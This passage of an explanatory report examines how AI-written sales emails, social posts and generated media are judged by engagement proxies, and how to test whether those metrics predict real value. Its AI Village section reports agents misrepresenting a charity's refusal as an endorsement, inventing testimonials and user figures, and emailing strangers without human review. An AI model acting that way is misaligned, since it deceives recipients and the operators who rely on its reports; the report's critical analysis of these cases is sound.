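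Gupta (2026), in *Dear Sir or Madam, please ignore the nine emails my AI wrote you*, reports that 77% of respondents said AI had improved their prospecting results. Yet a first meeting now took 6 to 10 attempts, up from 1 to 5 in 2018. Both can be true, because AI may help one team do better than its rivals, or save it time on research, while everyone's prospects become harder to reach. The model of depleted attention predicts this pattern, but the survey can't confirm that AI caused the change. Buyers' habits changed in other ways over those eight years, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of sellers. The ranges also look like answer options on a questionnaire, in which case the typical answer could have risen only from five attempts to six.

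Few of the same respondents rated AI-written email effective. In Demand Gen Report's *ValueSelling Report Finds Cold Calling Beats AI-Written Emails 6 to 1*, 74% rated client referrals effective, 47% cold calls and 8% personalised emails written by AI. The "6 to 1" compares how many people rated each method effective, not how well the methods work. If everyone answered, 8% is about a dozen respondents.

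ValueSelling emphasises that 39% of leaders reported a fear of the telephone among salespeople. Mobilo, a business-card company, points out that the figure was 48% in 2018, and that complaints about salespeople giving up too easily have also become less common. Growing timidity is therefore a poor explanation for the extra attempts.

A much larger survey by Salesforce (2026), which sells AI agents, found more enthusiasm. It covered over 4,000 sales professionals, and 94% of sales leaders who had agents called them critical. Respondents expected agents to cut research time by 34% and writing time by 36%. These are opinions and forecasts about the seller's workload, and a team can save that time while still sending emails that recipients don't want.

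Buyers often don't want the meeting that outreach emails are meant to secure. In a survey of 646 business buyers in August and September 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 67% preferred to buy without a sales representative. The question wasn't about email, and some of these buyers may welcome a message about a useful product. Still, the finding suggests that a booked meeting is better evidence of value to the operator than to the recipient.

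### Complaints as a hidden cost

A reply rate leaves out people who mark the email as spam. Mailbox providers judge a sender by its domain (the part of the address after the @), so complaints about a reckless sales campaign can also send the company's invoices and customer support emails to the spam folder.

Google and Yahoo tightened their rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's stricter requirements apply to senders of 5,000 or more messages a day. Both companies set the limit for the spam complaint rate at 0.3%. In May 2025, Microsoft began rejecting email from high-volume senders that fail technical checks on who sent it, but its rules didn't specify a complaint rate.

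The providers wrote these rules for personal accounts, such as gmail.com and outlook.com addresses. Sales emails to businesses mostly go to company addresses, where administrators and security products apply their own filters, and the thresholds are seldom published. A business sender can therefore damage its reputation without exceeding any published limit.

In the invented campaign, the plain subject line brings 8 complaints (0.08%) and "Re: our call" brings 35 (0.35%). Suppose providers respond by putting half of the next 10,000 emails in the spam folder, where nobody reads them. The operator goes back to the plain subject line and gets 40 interested replies instead of 80. The delivery rate hasn't changed, so the plain line appears to have stopped working, and a system that learns from replies might return to the misleading one.

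Sending fewer follow-ups, spaced further apart, may reduce this harm. In March 2026, Digital Applied increased the interval between emails from one day to three in 14 clients' campaigns. In the first month, the share of emails reaching the inbox rose from 73% to 91%, and the meeting rate rose by 18% for AI sequences and 11% for human ones. The agency had no comparison group and sells this kind of advice, but the result is plausible.

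Senders can also limit the damage without annoying fewer people. Korpak recommends spreading email over several domains and capping each mailbox at 30 to 50 messages a day, because a damaged main domain takes months to recover. This protects the company's ordinary email. It also lets the sender abandon a domain with a bad record, so the complaint rate on the remaining domains becomes a poorer measure of how recipients feel about the company.

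### Lost customers at 11x and a lost platform at Artisan

A TechCrunch investigation in March 2025 made 11x, a start-up that sells AI sales agents, the best-known commercial failure in this field. According to Korpak's summary, a former employee told TechCrunch that the company was losing 70–80% of its customers, most of them through a clause that let them leave after three months. *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, by OnlyCFO, reports the company's reply that it had lost many of its first customers but that retention was now 79%. The two figures could describe different groups of customers. AiSDR wrote that many of the claims matched what it had heard from customers and former 11x staff, but this is weak support because AiSDR competes with 11x.

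The disputed metric was contracted annual recurring revenue, which counts a contract at its full yearly value as soon as the customer signs. An employee estimated that 11x might report $14 million when the contracts that had survived the three-month clause came to about $3 million. This fits the alleged losses of 70–80%, which would leave $2.8 million to $4.2 million of the $14 million. However, both estimates came from employees and may not be independent. 11x said its investors knew which measure it used.

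The evidence linking this metric to the company's behaviour comes from former employees. These accounts do not show that customers left because the software optimized for replies. ZoomInfo, a data company that tried the product for a month, gave a simpler reason, that the product had "performed significantly worse than our SDR employees".

11x nevertheless listed ZoomInfo as a customer, and its AI phone agent repeated the claim to prospects after ZoomInfo's logo had disappeared from the website. Korpak attributes this to how 11x had configured the agent. If that is right, a person supplied the falsehood, whereas the prosecutors in the courtroom experiments learned to invent evidence.

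Artisan, another seller of AI sales agents, lost access to LinkedIn on 19 December 2025 and regained it about two weeks later. Korpak and *LinkedIn's AI Paradox* (2026) both report that LinkedIn objected to Artisan's use of its name and to data brokers that had scraped its site, although popular posts blamed spam. Neither reported reason involves replies or any other engagement metric. Automated outreach at scale needs a lot of contact data, so pressure to reach more people may have contributed, but that is an inference.

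### Agents that emailed strangers

The best-documented cases come from AI Village, an experiment with public logs in which the non-profit Sage gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. In late 2025 the organisers told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One agent built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and several versions of Anthropic's Claude began promoting it by email.

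AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that one charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the charity had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and told the other agents that this was "social proof". Over dozens of emails, the agents turned the rejection into a claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 made this claim while its memory file still recorded the rejection.

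The agents next promoted a daily word puzzle, which the organisers had asked them to make popular. They wrote to journalists about teachers who used it in class, and included invented testimonials and user numbers. In one case, the agent described the purpose in its reasoning as "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance."

The Claude agents attempted about 300 emails in the two weeks, and most contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses. The delivered emails got two replies, both refusals, although that response rate would be respectable for a sales team.

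The records show the assigned goals and the step in which an agent turned a refusal into an endorsement, but the claim that pressure to succeed caused the falsehoods is still an inference. No one was training the agents on replies, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven truthful emails under the same goals. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes such events as proof that a behaviour can occur, not as a measure of how often it does. The project ran only one copy of each model, and agents could pick up errors from one another. Tekofsky also reports that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from earlier in the year.

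Accurate emails caused more anger. On 25 December 2025 the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers. Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. The agent found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in the public record of a code change. It emailed him six paragraphs of praise, checked that its Sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59, and recorded the act as complete. Pike replied in public with a string of obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

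The logs record the agent's goal and the check it used. It counted emails sent, which is easier to raise than any engagement metric and gives no information about the recipient. A reply rate wouldn't have helped much. Another agent, GPT-5.2, sent an educational charity a thank-you note that said "No reply needed", so silence could have meant that the charity was pleased, was annoyed or never saw the note because it went to spam.

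*F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, from It's FOSS, quotes AI Village's summary, which mentions hundreds of unsolicited emails and complaints from two other programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum. In response, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time, but conceded that the instruction should probably have come when the agents started writing to charities.

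Willison objected less to the errors than to the lack of human review. On this view, even an accurate email would have been wrong, because only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. Binksmith defended the project by arguing that it can't learn how agents perform real tasks unless they can act in the world. That justifies giving agents an email account, but not letting them write to strangers without approval. A reviewer could have stopped the email to Pike in a few seconds.

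Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that newer agents in a later run raised $510 for charity, compared with about $2,000 in 2025. Meanwhile, Claude Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for AI agents, so an operator who judged the campaign by its output would have seen a large improvement. The comments probably didn't cause the shortfall, which Tekofsky attributes mainly to less public interest, partly because people could no longer join the agents' chat.

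### Chatbots that write first

Meta's chatbots are the clearest case of a company that wanted messages to bring people back. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on guidelines for Project Omni, in which contractors helped train customised chatbots to send unprompted follow-up messages. The project would "provide value for users" and help "to improve re-engagement and user retention", as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*. In the guidelines' example, a film chatbot asks whether the user has found any new favourite soundtracks.

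The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* reports that a Meta chatbot could send proactive messages only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and could not write again if that person ignored it. This rule is considerably gentler than the approach of the sales software IBM describes, which keeps following up when people don't reply. Contractors also checked whether the Meta chatbots' messages were relevant, friendly and within the rules.

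Secondhand reports therefore document the aim of retaining users. The feedback they describe is contractors' judgements, so it would be an inference to say that Meta selected or trained individual messages by how many people they brought back. Meta confirmed to Business Insider how the follow-ups worked but declined to say which features were already public.

If Meta did judge the feature by return visits, the five-message rule would make it look better than it was. People who have just sent a chatbot five messages are likely to come back anyway, like the daily Instagram users whose notification clicks added few visits. A user who answers one follow-up question about soundtracks and then leaves could also add a day to Meta's measure of engagement breadth. Meta could better measure renewed interest by comparing how often users later started a conversation unprompted with the rate in a random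 group that got no follow-ups.

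## Field records of automated publishing

Outreach goes to people the sender has picked, while a platform's ranking system determines who sees a post, video or web page. AI has made such material so cheap to produce that a publisher can put out thousands of items and see which ones rank well. Outsiders can count the resulting reactions, views and followers because platforms display them publicly, but they seldom know what publishers earn or what readers think.

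### AI writing on LinkedIn

Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, examined 995,629 public LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They left out posts under 50 words, which give a detector too little text to judge. The detector, EditLens, scored each remaining post from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited it.

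The main analysis compared posts by the same author, so an author's fame couldn't explain the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher than the author's other posts had 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments together) and was 3.0% longer. The effect on engagement is small. The middle half of posts scored between about 0.41 and 0.59, and moving from the bottom of that range to the top corresponds to about 2.8% more engagement, or two more reactions or comments on a post with the median total of 76.

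Comparisons between authors are less favourable to AI use. Authors whose average score was 0.1 higher got about 13% more comments per post but 1.4% less engagement overall, after adjusting for follower counts, which were missing for 63% of posts.

Ten measurable features of the posts accounted for 92% of the association between AI scores and engagement for the same author. Three of them help to show why extra engagement needn't mean that readers were better served:

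- Length accounted for 60% of the association. A longer post may contain more information or more padding.
- AI-assisted posts had fewer links, which accounted for another 34%. Posts with a link got 17% less engagement, perhaps because people who follow a link leave without reacting. An author can therefore gain reactions by leaving out the source.
- AI-assisted posts more often asked for comments, and such requests went with about 60% more comments. One post told readers to comment "TRUST" to receive something the author had promised. People who did so were paying for the offer, and may not have liked the post.

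Wu and colleagues also followed authors over time. Those whose average score rose by at least 0.1 between the first and second halves of their posting history got 5.6% more engagement per post and posted 10.7% more often. But authors whose scores fell by that much also posted 4.5% more often, so greater use of AI can explain only part of the extra output. The "productivity" in the paper's title refers only to the number of posts and words.

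The results are correlations and could mislead. The paper suggests that people who particularly want a post to spread may be more likely to use AI on it, and may also promote it in other ways.

The detector, EditLens, adds further doubt. It put 23.2% of the recent posts in its most AI-like class, but also 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT's release. The older posts averaged a score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for the recent ones. EditLens may therefore respond partly to a polished or formulaic style that some people already had before ChatGPT. Repeating the engagement comparison on the older posts would test this, since ChatGPT can't have written them.

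Nobody asked readers whether they found these posts useful. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that more engagement doesn't mean higher quality, and that AI could help individual authors while making the platform worse for everyone. This resembles the case of the 50 companies that all sent more emails to one purchasing manager.

### Likes and donations

Experiments can show whether AI writing causes a change in reactions. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two online experiments in the United States, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant saw six short appeals for real cancer charities, designed to look like posts on X. GPT-4.5 had written three and people had written the others, but participants didn't know which were which. The human writers in the first experiment had academic training in behavioural science. Those in the second were members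 of the public, who could win $10 for writing one of the ten most effective appeals.

The experiments measured actual giving, but with very little money. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities, and the researchers passed on the donations.

| Outcome, average per appeal | AI, first experiment | Human, first experiment | AI, second experiment | Human, second experiment |
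|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated | 14.2% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 10.5% |
| Reaction, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Persuasiveness, from 1 to 7 | 5.09 | 4.84 | 4.81 | 4.46 |

The AI appeals did better on every measure, but the difference in donations was only 0.15 cents per appeal in the first experiment and 0.28 cents in the second. Likes exaggerated the advantage, since authorship explained about 1.2% of the variation in likes in the first experiment and 0.2% of the variation in donations. Liking an appeal correlated weakly with giving to its charity, at 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second.

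Judging AI appeals by likes could also have misled a charity into deciding that personalisation wasn't worth the trouble. In the second experiment, tailoring appeals to the recipient's age, sex, politics and religiosity raised the average donation across AI and human appeals combined from 11.1% to 13.7% of the bonus. But for the AI appeals, it raised the average reaction only from 0.65 to 0.68, a difference that could easily be chance.

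The design can't show whether AI appeals would increase total giving. Everyone saw both kinds of appeal on one page, so a donation to one charity may have replaced a donation to another. People may also give away ten cents from a researcher more readily than their own money. The experiments included no professional fundraisers, so they don't show whether a charity that employs one would gain by switching to AI appeals.

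### AI images on Facebook

The best-known study of AI images published for profit is DiResta and Goldstein's *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024). It examined 125 Facebook Pages (public profiles that users can follow) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The Pages had a median of 81,000 followers. One image of a kitchen got 40 million views in the third quarter of 2023, which put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts. An image of Jesus as a crab, with the caption "Made it with my own hands!", got 209,000 reactions.

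These Pages didn't depend on their followers to reach people. Recommended posts from sources that users weren't connected to rose from 8% of views in Facebook's feed in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. DiResta and Goldstein suspect that the feed promoted AI images because it favours posts likely to get engagement, but they couldn't test this. They also chose Pages that used AI images, so their study doesn't show whether those images did better than ordinary photographs.

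The Pages seem to have made money in two main ways. Spam Pages linked in the first comment to websites full of advertisements, and some of these sites appeared to consist mainly of AI-written text. Scam Pages offered products that didn't exist or tried to get people's personal details. Some operators had taken over Pages with an existing audience. A band's Page with about 9,400 followers changed its name to "Life Nature", began posting AI images, and gained some 300,000 followers within a week. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked it. Growth that sudden may include fake accounts, so even the follower count was a doubtful measure of interest.

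Many viewers apparently didn't know the images were artificial. Some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting, while others posted warnings. The study doesn't estimate what share of viewers were fooled, and comments alone wouldn't be enough to work it out, because people who recognise a fake may just scroll past. Labels would have helped, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found no labels on the AI images it sampled on Facebook.

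### More recent counts

In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) checked the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated images or video, and only about half of those had an AI label. More than 80% of the AI-generated results came from accounts that specialise in automated production. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 such posts.

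These figures cover a few hashtags over a few days. They don't show whether TikTok's ranking favours AI material, because that would require knowing what share of all uploads is AI material.

Stanusch and colleagues mention, though they did not measure it themselves, that four of the ten YouTube channels with the most subscribers in May 2025 used AI-generated material in every video. Some of these channels showed signs of artificially inflated growth. One AI-made story about a cat that leaves her poor partner for a rich one has had 186.5 million views, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026). That is evidence of reach, but it doesn't show whether viewers enjoyed the story or watched out of disbelief.

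*Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up figures from six video generators and gets about 6.2 billion AI videos a year, more than half of them from Grok Imagine. For comparison, people upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, or about 7.3 billion a year. But many generated videos are drafts that their makers never publish, so these totals don't show what share of YouTube is AI-made.

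The measured share of web pages written by AI also depends on which pages are counted. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) draws on 71 snapshots of the public web, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Only 58% of the page captures had enough readable text to classify, so a percentage based on them describes the text-heavy part of the web. The study also uses links between sites to estimate people's exposure to each page, since many pages that nobody visits matter less than one popular article.

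### Mass-generated pages and Google's response

In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which it currently defines as generating many pages "for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings and not helping users". Such pages are usually unoriginal and of little use to readers. The rule applies whether people or software wrote them, and Google's examples include using generative AI to make many pages without adding value. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. The spam policies now also cover attempts to manipulate Google's AI-written answers, so they could apply to some of the page editing that the CHASE simulation imitated.

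The rule depends on purpose and value, which Google can't observe directly. To an automated system, a site with 10,000 accurate pages on spare parts may look much like one with 10,000 useless pages. Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) reports that its changes that spring reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. The figure is Google's own and covers changes to ranking as well as to the spam rules. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Spam Policies, Explained* says Google issued widespread manual penalties to sites with excessive AI-generated content.

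An invented example can show the incentives, since these accounts don't trace how any one site's traffic rose and fell. Suppose a company's website gets 50,000 visits a month from search, worth an average of 10 cents each in sales. The company publishes 20,000 AI-written pages at a total cost of $1,000, and they bring in another 100,000 visits a month. Most of the new visitors wanted something else, so their visits are worth an average of only 1 cent each. Traffic has tripled, but monthly income has risen by only a fifth, from $5,000 to $6,000.

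After six months, the new pages have earned $6,000, or $5,000 after costs. Google then penalises the whole site. The company deletes the pages, but visits to its original pages stay 80% lower for the next six months. The lost visits cost the company $24,000, leaving it $19,000 worse off over the year. Anyone who judged the project by traffic would have called it a success until the month of the penalty.

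A publisher that put the same pages on a new site would lose nothing when Google removed them. If they attracted as many visits, it would keep the $5,000 and could start again under another name. The penalty therefore deters companies with an established site much more than it deters operators of disposable ones. (Google's list of abuses includes creating multiple sites to hide the scale of the content.)

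### YouTube's rules on payment

YouTube mainly responds by withholding money. Its "inauthentic content" policy, which took that name in July 2025, covered "mass-produced or repetitive content". In July 2026 YouTube replaced this section with three more specific ones. YouTube now refuses to pay channels for:

- generic or repetitive content, which looks as though it came from a template or feels repetitive after several videos
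- unsatisfying or off-putting content, which relies on emotionally manipulative formulas, copies existing formats too closely, or tries to startle people "for the sole purpose of getting views"
- AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics such as health, law, finance or politics

According to *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026), a spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules hadn't changed. However, the guidance is now stricter on one point. Under the earlier YouTube text, a channel was fine if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. Under the new text, each video should also have creative, educational or other value. Variety alone was a weak test, because an AI system can change the characters and setting of every video with almost no extra work.

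YouTube's head of trust and safety, Matt Halprin, explained the second category in a video quoted in TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). He said viewers find emotionally manipulative videos off-putting and "don't want to come back to that channel, or maybe even the platform". If he is right, view counts overstate the value of such videos to both YouTube and the audience. But Halprin gave no figures, and YouTube also has to satisfy advertisers.

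A channel that loses its payments can usually stay online. The rule therefore gives people less reason to make such videos for advertising revenue, but does much less to stop someone who uses them to sell a fake product elsewhere.

### Who profits and who loses

The scam Pages on Facebook are the clearest case of publishers profiting while readers lose, since people who pay for a product that doesn't exist get nothing. Websites full of advertisements are probably another case, although some visitors may find what they wanted. Nobody knows how common such cases are. DiResta and Goldstein looked for deceptive or undisclosed AI images, so the share of scams in their sample is weak evidence about AI publishing in general. They also had no access to the operators' accounts.

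When a company annoys its readers with thousands of poor pages and then disappears from search results, both the company and its readers lose. Google's manual penalties suggest that this happens, but Google doesn't report how much the penalised sites had earned beforehand, and some will have made a profit anyway. Publishers also lose money on pages that nobody finds, though these pages do readers little harm.

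Publishers and readers can both gain when AI helps someone say something worthwhile. In the LinkedIn study, authors in Pakistan and India posted almost entirely in English and had slightly higher AI scores than those in the United States and Britain. If some of them were using AI to write more clearly in a second language, their readers may have benefited too. The donation experiments give firmer evidence that publishers gain, since charities received slightly more from AI appeals than from human ones. It is unknown whether the donors were glad afterwards, or what share of AI-assisted publishing benefits both sides.

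## Testing whether a metric predicts value

Before letting a system optimise clicks, an operator can check whether raising clicks also raises purchases, renewals or other outcomes the operator wants. The usual shortcut is to see whether people who click more also buy or renew more. They nearly always do, but this is very weak evidence that raising clicks would raise purchases or renewals.

### Why a correlation across users is not enough

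Suppose a subscription service emails 10,000 customers. Among the 2,000 who are keen, 50% click and 90% later renew. Among the 8,000 who are lukewarm, 10% click and 40% renew. Within each group, clicking has no effect on renewal. Yet 68% of clickers renew, compared with 46% of non-clickers, because more than half of the clickers are keen.

A teasing subject line then doubles the lukewarm group's click rate to 20%, which adds 800 clicks. An operator who trusted the correlation would expect about 170 extra renewals, but there are none because the new clickers are no keener than before.

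The operator could compare equally interested people if it knew how interested each one was, but it seldom does. Sigerson and colleagues note that active users also tend to stay for reasons such as having more free time. They cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which compared estimates from ordinary user data with the experimental results. The estimates were often biased, even with detailed statistical controls, and some had the wrong sign.

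### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when an early measurement can replace a late outcome in a clinical trial. Among people with the same early result and the same background, knowing which treatment someone received must not improve the prediction of the outcome. For averages, this is

E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X]

where E is an average, Y is the outcome, T is the version a person received, S is the proxy metric and X is what the operator knew about the person beforehand.

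The condition fails if a message affects the outcome without going through the proxy, for example by annoying people who never click. It can also fail when the whole effect goes through the proxy, as Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, shows with two equations:

S = T + U

Y = S + U

Suppose a customer's value is their number of clicks plus their keenness, which the operator can't see. With plain subject lines, clicks equal keenness, so value is twice the number of clicks and each extra click appears to be worth 2. A teasing subject line adds one click but no keenness, so it raises value by only 1.

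### The surrogate paradox

A worse failure is the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises a proxy that is positively correlated with the outcome, yet lowers the outcome itself. In this invented example, a shop tests each email subject line on 1,000 randomly chosen past customers.

| | Plain subject line | Teasing subject line |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 100 | 200 |
| Purchases by people who click | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
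| Purchases by people who don't | 18 (2%) | 8 (1%) |
| All purchases | 38 | 28 |

With either line, clickers are ten times as likely to buy as non-clickers. An operator who knew the purchase rates only for the plain line would expect the teasing line to bring 56 purchases (20% of 200 plus 2% of 800), twice the real number. Prentice's condition fails because the purchase rate among clickers depends on which line they saw.

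A proxy can also misstate the size of an effect while getting its direction right. Chen analyses a public experiment in which a retailer sent 64,000 customers one of two promotional emails or none. Email raised the share who visited the website from 10.6% to 16.7% and the share who bought something from 0.57% to 1.07%. Visitors who had received an email were also slightly more likely to buy than those who had not (6.4% compared with 5.4%), so an estimate based on visits understated the effect on purchases by about 25%.

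That one-point difference among visitors might be chance, and a test for such violations usually missed it. When Chen hid four-fifths of the purchase records, the test flagged a violation in only 11% of repetitions. A proxy that passes such a test may still be a bad one. In simulations with 10,000 people, violations in which 9% to 37% of the effect bypassed the proxy were too small to detect in most datasets but large enough to make the confidence intervals unreliable.

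### Combining early signals

The surrogate index, a method by the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues that reached final publication in 2026, combines several early signals into one prediction of a late outcome. The operator first fits a prediction formula to old data in which the outcome is known. It then applies the formula to everyone in a new experiment and compares the average predictions for the two versions. An invented formula might be

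predicted chance of renewal = 0.40 + 0.05 × visits in the first week − 0.20 × unsubscribed

where "unsubscribed" is 1 for people who left the mailing list and 0 for everyone else. If a new email raises average visits by 0.2 and unsubscribes by 3 percentage points, the predicted change is 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.20 × 0.03 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. Visits alone would have suggested a full point.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the method:

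- Nothing hidden influences both which version people receive and how they respond. Random assignment ensures this.
- The early signals together satisfy Prentice's condition.
- The signals predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), adding signals to a surrogate index makes it more plausible that together they capture the whole effect. Hidden causes such as keenness can still make the index overestimate long-term effects.

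*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares the index's predictions with real long-term results at Netflix. The index used 14 days of data to predict effects over 63 days for 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation algorithms. It selected 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched after the full 63 days, and 79% of the changes it selected were ones Netflix would have launched. None of the changes it selected turned out to be significantly harmful.

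Zhang and colleagues also report that the two methods reached the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Always predicting "no significant effect" would have matched the 63-day results 79% of the time. The 95% figure may also be too high, because the index found no significant effect in 86.5% of cases, and the gap between 79% and 86.5% alone implies disagreement in at least 7.5%. The test was also easier than predicting renewals from clicks, since the index used early values of the same metric and the first 14 days counted towards the 63-day average.

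*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) shows that a fitted index can be better than optimising an early version of the outcome. After the first month, its index gave estimates indistinguishable from the real effects on 18-month revenue. A policy optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

If some of the outcomes have already arrived, the operator can use them to correct the index. Chen recommends a method called prediction-powered inference:

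estimate = known effect + λ × (predicted effect for everyone − predicted effect for people with known outcomes)

The known effect comes from people whose outcomes have arrived, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get. In the retailer's data, this method removed nearly all the bias, but the typical error was only about 3% smaller than without predictions. The people with known outcomes must be a random sample. If they are the ones who joined first, and the effect is growing over time, the estimate will be too low.

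### Checking a proxy against past experiments

An operator with a record of past A/B tests can check whether the tests that raised the proxy also raised the long-run outcome, which avoids relying on differences between users. In this invented record, people wrote the texts for the first six tests and a new generator produced those for the last two.

| Test | Change in click rate (points) | Change in renewal rate (points) |
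|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| 5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 6 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| 7 (generator) | +1.2 | −0.4 |
| 8 (generator) | +1.6 | −0.6 |

For the first six tests, the covariance of the effects on clicks and renewals is 0.12, and the variance of the effects on clicks is 0.20. The slope of the fitted line is 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6, so each extra point of clicks is associated with 0.6 extra points of renewals. Six tests are too few to establish this firmly, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.01 to 1.19.

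The slope is also probably too steep. If one group happens to have a larger share of keen customers, its clicks and renewals will both be higher, even if the email had no effect. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by reshuffling which users count as having received the new version. Reshuffling removes any real effects, but tests with high apparent effects on one metric still tend to have high apparent effects on the other.

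Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, correct for this by subtracting the shared noise, which an operator can estimate from its user data:

corrected slope = (observed covariance − noise covariance) ÷ (observed variance − noise variance)

Suppose the click estimates have a standard error of 0.2 points, the renewal estimates have one of 0.25 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The noise variance for clicks is 0.2² = 0.04, and the noise covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.04. Subtracting these from the observed variance of 0.20 and the observed covariance of 0.12 gives a corrected slope of (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.5.

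The error can be large even at Netflix. When Bibaut and colleagues limited each experiment to a million users, the uncorrected slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. The correction reduced the bias in the covariance by a median of about 63%.

A line through zero with a slope of 0.5 predicts that the generator's two tests would raise renewals by 0.6 and 0.8 points. Renewals instead fell by 0.4 and 0.6 points, and noise of about 0.25 points is unlikely to explain gaps that large. Adding both tests to the record changes the uncorrected slope from 0.6 to −0.12, but the new line fits neither the human-written texts nor the generated ones. The operator would do better to treat the two kinds of text as separate groups.

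Another way to remove shared noise is to split the users in each test. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) chose a winning version using some of the users, then measured its effect on the business outcome among the rest, so that chance results in the first group couldn't inflate the measured effect. Using 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated that a new launch rule would have increased total gains by 33%. The evidence was only suggestive (p-values between 0.07 and 0.09), but Netflix adopted the rule.

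*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) questions whether operators should always remove the noise, because a better estimate of each proxy's quality can produce a worse ranking of proxies. Suppose the true covariance with the outcome is 1.0 for proxy A and 0.8 for proxy B, and shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B. The observed covariances are then 2.0 and 1.2, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the noise shrinks the gap to 0.2 but leaves the uncertainty from having few experiments unchanged, so ranking the two as reliably as before would take 16 times as many experiments.

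Provenzano studied 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando. In simulations based on these experiments, the uncorrected ranking put 81.7% of pairs in the right order, while the strongest correction put only 64.3% in the right order. A mild correction, which adjusted only the variance of the proxy, did best at 85.4%. A few experiments with large effects dominated the record, so for the typical proxy it contained only about as much information as ten equally informative experiments.

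Leaving the noise in helped because the Zalando metrics that were correlated across customers also tended to respond together to changes. Bibaut and colleagues note that clickbait can break this link, since more of it can raise clicks and lower purchases even when the two are correlated across users. An operator choosing a metric for an automated writer therefore has more reason than Zalando did to correct for the noise, and can check the metric with Provenzano's method of splitting users into halves.

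### Sensitivity against agreement

A useful proxy has to respond clearly in a short test (sensitivity) and move in the same direction as the outcome (agreement). *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* reports a trade-off between the two across 70 metrics and more than 300 Google experiments. A single word in a headline can affect whether someone clicks, while the decision to renew depends on many other things.

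*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* combines the two properties in one measure:

proxy quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true effects)

The true correlation is between the real effects on the proxy and on the outcome, without sampling noise. The noise variance shrinks as a test gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. With invented figures:

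| | Clicks | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| True correlation with the outcome | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Noise variance ÷ variance of true effects, small test | 0.5 | 8 |
| Proxy quality, small test | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Proxy quality, test ten times larger | 0.39 | 0.60 |

Clicks predict value better than return visits in the small test, but the reverse is true in the large one. A company that adopts clicks as its metric while it is small should therefore reconsider as its audience grows.

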